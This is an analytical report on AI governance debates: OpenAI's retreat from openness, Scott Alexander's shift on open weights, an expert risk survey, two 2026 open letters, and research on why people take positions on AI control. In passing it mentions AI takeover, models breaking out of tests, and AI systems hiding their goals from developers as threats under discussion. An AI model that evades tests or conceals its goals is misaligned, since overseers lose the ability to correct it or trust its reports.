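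Strict rules can drive away the countries that matter most. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. A reluctant power might accept at least some limits on AI if they were set out in separate, narrower agreements.

Having several institutions lets countries and campaigners choose where to pursue an issue. Campaigners who had made little progress on landmines in one forum moved to another and won a ban. Rich countries used the same tactic to move intellectual property disputes to bodies that suited them, despite protests from developing countries. Cooperation among separate institutions can also lead to a central one, as when trade agreements led to the WTO, though this took decades.

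Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". It might achieve little and still block better efforts, or fail so publicly that governments give up on the idea. They suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and rules that can be added in stages. They add that a new institution may not help at all if the obstacle is that powerful countries don't want limits. This was a large part of the problem Baruch faced.

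The historical examples illustrate these considerations but can't show how often central institutions succeed. Trade barriers and carbon emissions also cause damage gradually, so a slow institution can still be useful, whereas an AI takeover might leave no time for a second attempt. Most of the considerations apply whichever AI catastrophe a person fears. Among people who fear misalignment equally, those who expect dangerous systems within three years have reason to prefer a quick agreement among a few countries, while those who expect them in thirty have time to wait for a broader one.

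### OpenAI becomes less open

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages in which OpenAI's founders gave their reasons for changing their policy as they were changing it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later, he called the "distributed version of the future" the safest. Musk worried especially about Google-owned DeepMind and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

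OpenAI's founders feared concentration of power, and their remedy was to create another developer that would publish its research. The founding statement of OpenAI (2015) says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely", so the promise may have been conditional from the start. The emails support this reading, since Altman had already proposed that the board approve any release that might endanger humanity.

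Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone sent Musk Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay that argued against the company's plan for openness. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing all the science was still the right strategy for a while because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

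OpenAI (2024) recalls realizing in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power a year, far more than the founders thought a nonprofit could raise. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy warned Musk that publishing might help Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. In a draft of its charter that April, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it created a company that could offer investors a limited profit. It also declined to release a language model in full. According to ACM SIGAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized that decision as a threat to the norm of open publication.

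Musk later sued, and Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Commercial interest is a plausible reason OpenAI became less open, because a company that needs billions from investors has good reason not to give its research to competitors. Sutskever's remark about recruitment suggests that OpenAI's earlier openness was also partly self-interested.

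But Sutskever gave his safety argument for closing three years before OpenAI formed a company with investors, when it had nothing to sell. Karpathy's argument doesn't depend on greed either, because someone who fears the largest company has a reason to stop publishing if that company benefits most from published research. The emails therefore show self-interest on both sides of the change, but they are weak evidence that it was the main cause of the closing. They are also not a neutral sample, since OpenAI published some of them to defend itself against Musk and the rest came out through the lawsuit.

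The original fear of concentrated control seems to have persisted as OpenAI became less open. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected to terms that would have given Musk control, writing that OpenAI's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They still wanted a strong competitor to Google, so they changed their position on openness much more than on the number of developers. The charter did make an exception to the preference for more than one developer. If a careful project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, to avoid a race that left no time for safety.

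### Scott Alexander becomes neutral

In the essay that reached Musk, Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI system until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. Altman had told an interviewer that many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor, as good people do now. Alexander replied that this assumed people could control such systems at all. He agreed that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he thought a sudden jump from animal-level to superhuman intelligence was a serious possibility.

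By August 2026 he was neutral on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier developer. But someone who downloads a model can use it without having the computing power to develop it much further.

This is a fairly clear case of a changed factual belief leading to a changed policy. Alexander still fears misalignment and still thinks nobody knows how to align AI, but he now believes Dr. Amoral would need an enormous data center as well as a download. He gave this explanation himself a decade later, though it fits his original argument well. Hibbard (2016) had already predicted that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial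 Intelligence*, a reply written within three months of Alexander's essay.

Computing power explains only part of Alexander's change of position. He also relies on the lead that closed models have over open ones, and on his argument that misuse would give warning. He seems to take concentrated power more seriously too, which is at least partly a change in what he values or fears. In 2015 he wrote "So Google takes over the world? Fine", and considered that outcome trivial next to extinction. In 2026 he thought open weights could decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

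The two essays also address different kinds of openness, since the 2015 one is about publishing research and the 2026 one is about publishing weights. If a company published its training methods, a careless rival with a million chips could still act as Dr. Amoral, so the 2015 essay's objection to open research may still hold.

OpenAI and Alexander both learned that advanced AI requires a lot of computing power, but they responded in opposite ways. OpenAI decided to raise billions of dollars and stop helping a richer competitor, while Alexander became less worried about strangers downloading the technology. Their different interests may partly explain this, since only OpenAI had to pay for the computers. OpenAI was also worried about Google, which had the computing power to make full use of a published discovery, whereas Alexander had been worried about strangers who lacked it.

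## What experts believe and what advocates stand to gain

OpenAI and Scott Alexander drew opposite conclusions from the same fact about computing power, but two cases can't show what usually shapes people's positions. Surveys record what larger groups fear, and two open letters from July 2026 give the recommendations of hundreds of companies and more than a thousand AI company employees.

### What 272 experts fear

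For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organizations take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

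| Risk in the survey | Closest threat model | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or misalignment | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | Structural risk | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

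The match with the four threat models is rough. "Power centralization", for instance, includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as a seizure of power.

The survey gives little reason to call any of these threats the main one. The first four had almost identical average severity, between 3.47 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the 95% range for power centralization alone runs from 12% to 25%. When all the experts picked their three biggest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by power centralization with 24%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received from random picks.

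The probabilities may well be too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own specialties, which they may find especially worrying. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters.

The table also doesn't show that individual experts fear several threats at once. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The 21% for weapons and the 18% for power centralization could therefore come largely from different people. But anyone who holds the average view will get contradictory advice from the usual mapping, which pairs misuse with closed weights and concentration of power with open ones.

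Such a person needs an estimate of how much each arrangement changes each risk. Suppose that closing all weights would cut the risk of misuse by a fifth and raise the risk of concentrated power by a fifth. Starting from the experts' averages, closing would remove 4.2 percentage points of risk and add 3.6, so it would do slightly more good than harm if both catastrophes are equally bad. If it cut misuse by only a tenth, it would remove 2.1 points and still add 3.6, so it would do more harm than good. The threat estimates are the same in both cases, so they would settle the question only for someone who considers one threat far more likely or far worse than the other.

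Experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralization by only about two fifths, the smallest proportional reduction among the five risks. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures, so experts may have imagined different ones.

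The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Some argued that preventing harm at the developer is better than reacting to it later. This supports strong oversight of developers, but it doesn't settle how many developers there should be or whether they should publish their models' weights. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work.

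Two surveys of the public come closer to connecting fears with policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyzes 14,239 observations, people's preferences on regulation varied strongly with how risky they thought AI was, and much less with political ideology or trust in government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a representative American survey from 2023 to study how perceived risk and trust relate to support for weaker or stronger regulation.

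The 2026 result is some evidence that fear matters more than ideology, at least among people with no stake in the industry. But wanting stricter regulation is different from choosing between open and closed weights, or between one developer and ten. A proper test of the mapping would require asking the same people how likely they think each threat is and which arrangement they prefer, which none of these three surveys did.

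### Two letters in one week

On July 24, 2026, 25 technology companies and organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. NVIDIA and the other signers asked American policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American officials had accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed.

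Four days after the Open Weights letter, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace, but didn't ask anyone to slow down now.

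akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories saved on launch day, has 1,134 people. Of these, 98% worked for Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) or Meta (62). The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

| | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Companies and organizations | Employees of AI companies |
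| Main fear | A few providers controlling AI | AI research outrunning human control |
| Openness | No premature restrictions on open models | No position |
| Frontier developers | Keep several | No position |
| Oversight | Protections tied to demonstrated harms | Tools for a common limit on speed |

OpenAI backed both letters as a company. It joined the Open Weights letter within days, and its endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Google and Meta signed the Open Weights letter, and senior people at both, including Meta's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as individuals. Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* but did not sign the Open Weights letter.

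Someone can consistently support both letters, because one is about access to models and the other is about how fast companies develop better ones. A government could let companies publish the weights of any model that passes a safety test while limiting how much computing power they devote to automated research. Boaz Barak, who favors wide access to AI, and Dean Ball, who thinks open weights would eventually concentrate power, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

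The two requests could still conflict. If an open-weight model were good enough to automate AI research, inspectors would have many more places to watch. A limit on speed would also have to apply to developers of open models, who might consider it the kind of premature restriction they oppose. The letters' requests are easiest to meet together while open models lag behind or governments can keep track of the largest data centers.

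*Pacing the Frontier* is also vague, which helped it attract signatures. Mowshowitz, who supports it, says people could sign without accepting a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI complains that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that break out of tests today or to future systems that wipe out humanity.

The signers' comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposes stopping and hopes for a future with many superintelligent systems, but thinks controlling the pace would help keep them varied. People with different fears can therefore support the same kind of oversight, though they may disagree again when somebody proposes using the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More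 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Three days after the Open Weights letter came out, Dario Amodei published Anthropic's policy. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants to restrict China's access to chips, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

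Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and, for some uses, strengthen competition. But he has doubts about the balance between attackers and defenders, and he rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wants tests to settle both points.

Anthropic did not sign, but it agrees with the signers in opposing a ban and wanting targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. The signers want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants developers to look for dangers before release. This difference matters most for harms that would be very large the first time they occurred, such as a pandemic.

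### Who profits from which arrangement

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) finds self-interest on every side, including among academics whose research depends on open models. Artzi is one of these academics, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

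| Business | Examples | Effect of open weights on the business | Public argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA | More models need more chips, and no single customer grows large enough to design its own | Defenders need AI they can inspect and run themselves |
| Cloud services | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Customers rent computers to run free models | Competition and customer choice |
| Hosting models | Hugging Face | More models to host | Open models help defenders respond |
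| Closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Free alternatives push prices down | Anthropic: nobody can recall released weights. OpenAI: openness within a national framework |

Business interests predict the positions of chip companies well, but those of companies that sell closed models less well. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar products, and both were preparing to go public, but only OpenAI signed the Open Weights letter. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open models, and OpenAI's business did not change that week.

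OpenAI's position may not have changed much either. Its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and the company has its own open-weight model. Signing also committed OpenAI to little, because the letter doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

It isn't clear which policy would be more profitable for these two companies. Axios notes that cheap open models could reduce their profit margins, but that restrictions could also hurt them by raising the cost of AI and slowing its adoption. This makes it hard to predict from the profit motive which policy they would favor.

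Beliefs can also determine a person's interests. Someone who thinks open weights are dangerous is more likely to found or join a company that keeps its models closed. Their position then matches their company's interests, even though the company didn't cause them to hold it.

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. A common limit on speed would affect all three companies, so the fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google probably has more to do with who works at each company and how much its leaders encouraged signing. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers were anonymous, which is a little surprising if signing simply served their employers.

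### Do both letters protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns that rules for open models could become regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape regulation to keep out competitors. Scott (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, arguing that the two letters together lead to a two-tier arrangement, in which AI spreads throughout society but a few companies keep the most powerful systems and the infrastructure.

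Even with open weights, a few companies still control chips and cloud services, and several of them signed the letter. Controlling the pace of frontier research could make the leading companies indispensable to the governments that regulate them, since those companies have most of the expertise. Scott accepts that restraint may be necessary and that many signers are sincere, but he objects that neither letter gives the public or AI workers any power over the technology.

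Regulation can protect incumbents even when nobody intends it to. If testing costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on tests, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would spare most small companies, but not one that builds a very capable open model. Anthropic has the most reason to fear that kind of competitor, but that kind of model also most needs testing.

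Anthropic has supported rules that would burden it. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic's choice is evidence of sincerity, but it isn't conclusive, because strict rules can still favor a company that can meet them more easily than its rivals.

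Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by rejecting a ban on American businesses using open models. He says a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which "has never been my goal". Opposing a measure that would help his own company makes him more credible. However, restricting chips and distillation would also slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, so Anthropic could get much of the same protection without a ban. Still, his main argument for those restrictions is the danger from authoritarian governments, and the merit of that argument doesn't depend on what Anthropic stands to gain.

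A motive can't refute an argument, because whether hospitals can repair their software before criminals attack doesn't depend on who raises the question. But a motive does affect how much a reader should learn from the fact that someone takes a position. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that open weights help attackers more than defenders, and a company that sells closed models would say they do 95% of the time if it were true and 90% if it were false. Hearing the company say so should raise the reader's estimate only to 51%. If an independent researcher would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false, hearing it from the researcher instead should raise the estimate to 73%.

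NVIDIA's claim that defenders need open models should be discounted in the same way, though evidence that outsiders can check, such as a repeatable test, should not be. Artzi is scathing about the interests involved but still says the safety reasons for closed models are "not invalid".

### Disliking the remedy

Interests explain little of the disagreement among people who have little money at stake. Asawa and Gonzalez observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that people who share the goals of innovation, democratic accountability and less catastrophic risk reach very different conclusions. Values might explain some of the difference.

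Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes seriously the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he nevertheless opposes centralized access, because he thinks democracy and open science both depend on distrust of concentrated power. He points out that Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought it had the right to make that decision.

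He wants governments and philanthropists to fund a "research commons" where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private company. Databricks signed the Open Weights letter, so his interests may also play a part, but the commons is quite different from what Databricks sells. Scott also fears concentrated power but wants a different remedy, public and worker control over AI, which open weights don't provide.

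According to the theory of cultural cognition, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people tend to judge risks in ways that fit the values of their groups. Someone who dislikes regulation of business, for example, may be slow to accept that an industry is dangerous.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

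Liberals reacted in a similar way to violent home break-ins. When the proposed answer was looser gun laws, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If about thirty Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 56 percentage points. A more charitable interpretation is also possible. Republicans who read a call for a carbon tax may have concluded that political opponents wrote the text and trusted its forecast less. They would then be applying the same discount for motives, but to a source whose motives they had to guess.

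Larger studies of climate messages suggest caution about big effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 people in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six messages significantly changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between parties. Campbell and Kay are among the study's authors.

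None of these experiments was about AI, but solution aversion could easily affect both sides of the dispute over control. A person who distrusts governments may dismiss misalignment because the usual remedies are licenses, inspectors and treaties. Someone who finds open weights reckless may dismiss the danger of a coup because many people who fear one recommend open weights. People could also exaggerate a threat because they already like its remedy. The usual mapping from threats to positions on control would then appear in a survey even if nobody had derived their position from a threat.

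*Pacing the Frontier* may have gained support because few people dislike the remedy it proposes. Mowshowitz credits its success partly to the word "pacing", which sounds less drastic than "pause" or "shutdown", and partly to its request for tools rather than an immediate slowdown. More than a thousand employees signed its warning that AI development could get out of control. Solution aversion could explain their support, but they may also have believed the warning all along and preferred a milder request.

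### What would separate the explanations

A correlation between fears and policy preferences can't show which came first. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more strongly in climate change were also more supportive of a carbon tax or a cap on emissions, whether they were Democrats, independents or Republicans. They point out that dislike of the policies might have reduced belief in the problem. A survey that found a similar correlation for AI would be just as ambiguous, so researchers would have to change either fears or policy preferences and test whether the other changes too.

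| What drives positions | What to change | What should then move |
|---|---|---|
| Threat estimates | Evidence about how likely a threat is | The preferred arrangement |
| Beliefs about how arrangements work | Evidence about, say, whether attackers or defenders gain more | The preferred arrangement, with the threat estimate unchanged |
| Interests | A person's employer or a company's business | The public position, without new evidence |
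| Values | Which remedy people read about | The threat estimate |

A simple experiment could test for solution aversion. All participants would read the same evidence that AI systems can hide their goals from their developers. Half would then read that the remedy is a government license for every large model, and the other half that it is open publication of safety research. If the first remedy made opponents of regulation less likely to believe the evidence than the second did, their values would be affecting their view of the threat. A parallel test could present evidence of a possible coup, followed by either open weights or stronger courts as the remedy.

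Such an experiment would need far more people than Campbell and Kay had. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 50% to 40% requires about 385 people in each group. If the effect is closer to those in the climate megastudy, such as a fall from 43% to 40%, each group needs about 4,200.

Surveying the same experts more than once could also test whether their views on threats drive their positions on control. Saeri and colleagues finished their survey before the events of 2026, so they could repeat it and add questions about openness, the number of developers and oversight. If threats drive positions, an expert whose estimate of misalignment risk had doubled since 2025 should now favor tighter control. But the original survey didn't ask about positions on control, so measuring a change in them would take at least two new rounds.

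A few people have described how they changed their minds. Before the Hugging Face incident, Mowshowitz opposed forcing AI companies to slow down for its own sake and thought it premature. Afterward, as his view of the threat changed, he wrote that OpenAI might need to halt to solve severe misalignment problems and that preparing for coordinated action had become more urgent. Alexander and Kokotajlo still feared misalignment but became more favorable to openness, because they had changed their minds about who could use published research or whether secrecy would prevent a race.

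All three were explaining themselves in public, and people don't always know why they changed their minds. Studying job changes would provide a check that doesn't rely on their explanations. If researchers who leave a closed-model company for a chip company soon start to favor open weights without citing new evidence, their interests become a more plausible cause. Some may have left because their views had already changed, so a good study would need a record of what they thought before they started looking for another job.
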